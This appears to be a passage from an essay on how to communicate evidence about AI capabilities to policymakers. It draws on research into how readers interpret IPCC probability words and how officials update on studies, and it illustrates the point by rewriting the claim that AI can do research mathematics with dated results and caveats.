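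Readers don't interpret the probability words as the panel intends. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the panel meant. For both "very likely" and "very unlikely", people's answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their answers also varied widely and were related to their politics and their views on climate change.

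Budescu and colleagues repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), with much the same result. Giving participants the official table to consult was not enough. They did better when the sentence included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", though many still gave answers outside the range. The participants were members of the public, and officials who work with such reports every day may do better, but they too presumably learned the everyday meanings of these words before the official ones.

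The probability scale would work poorly for model abilities unless writers specified what each probability referred to. If a model has an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt, then success on the next attempt is "likely", success on all of the next ten is "unlikely" ($0.8^{10}$, or about 11%), and at least one success in the next ten is "virtually certain". An official who read that the model was "likely to succeed" couldn't tell which of these the writer meant, or whether the writer meant something else, such as a 70% chance that the model could do the task at all.

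The bottom of the scale is also too coarse for rare failures. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from zero to 1%, so rates of one harmful answer in a million and one in a hundred would get the same label. Stating the frequency would be better here.

The confidence scale is more promising. A summary may report that a model can't do a task whether it failed five times out of five or 300 times out of 300, though five failures are much weaker evidence. A label of "low confidence" or "high confidence" would distinguish the two results. The label could also reflect factors other than the number of attempts, such as whether the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance. Any statement about whether AI helped the novices in the biology laboratory trial would get a "low confidence" label, despite the trial's careful design, because so few people finished.

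Agreement among experts would be harder to grade. The climate panel's experts mostly agree on what counts as evidence about the climate. If a similar panel asked a mathematician, a lawyer and a linguist whether models can reason, it would have to record low agreement, and a minister might take that to mean that nobody knows what the models can do. Such a panel would have to grade narrower statements. The evidence and agreement on whether the Riemann proof is correct are about as strong as they ever get, but there is little evidence of any kind on how much of it Claude could have done with a less expert guide.

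### What officials do with research

Economists have tested how officials respond to research, though on subjects other than AI. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. When they told mayors about research showing that reminder letters get people to pay their taxes, their municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. In a related experiment, officials changed their beliefs when they learned a study's results. They valued large studies more than small ones, but on average they didn't distinguish between studies from rich countries and studies from poor ones.

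Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How do policymakers update their beliefs?*, ran experiments with policymakers and development staff. They found that participants changed their beliefs more in response to good news than bad news, and paid too little attention to the width of a study's confidence interval.

So the officials did listen, but they tended to miss where a result came from and how uncertain it was. If the same holds for AI, they will be more likely to notice a model's success rate than the harness, the budget and the choice of problems behind it. But a mayor can try reminder letters for a year and count the money that comes in, while a minister deciding whether a model could help an attacker may get no such feedback until it is too late. In the meantime, companies and campaigners will offer their own interpretations.

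### Rewriting "AI can do research mathematics"

Each part of the sentence "AI can do research mathematics" leaves something out. "AI" might be one company's best model or any chatbot, and "can" might mean once or every time. "Do" hides how much people helped, and "research mathematics" covers both a lemma that takes an afternoon and the Riemann hypothesis. A version for a policymaker in December 2026 might read:

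In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and computers have checked the proof. In October, independent mathematicians gave five AI systems one attempt at ten unpublished research problems with fairly short known proofs. The best system solved nine and the worst solved none. OpenAI reports that its model fully solved about 6% of a list of about 4,000 open problems. Specialists may take a long time to detect a wrong proof if a computer can't check it. No one knows how much the Riemann proof depended on the mathematician's guidance, and none of these results measures how well the models reason outside mathematics.

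The best result and the rates are in separate sentences so that readers don't confuse them. Both rates are needed because a reader who saw only the nine out of ten would expect a model to solve most problems that mathematicians are stuck on, while one who saw only the 6% might not realize that each of those problems had been open. The sentence names OpenAI because the 6% is the company's own figure.

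The statement is more than a hundred words long, and somebody will shorten it. It is safer for the writer to do this than to leave it to a press office:

> With an expert's guidance, AI has proved one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. It also solves many research problems with short proofs, but only a small share of open problems. People or computers still have to check its work.

This leaves out the numbers and the system names but keeps the guidance, the limits and the checking. Which details to keep should depend on the decision. An agency that funds mathematics has to budget for referees, so it needs the sentence about errors. An agency that protects encrypted communications cares most about the best result, because one new method for breaking a code would be enough, and it should not treat the 6% as reassuring.

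Both versions also need a date. In June, the first version would have opened with the unit distance conjecture, and the best system would have solved six problems instead of nine. An official still relying on the June version in December would underestimate the models, even though it was accurate when written.
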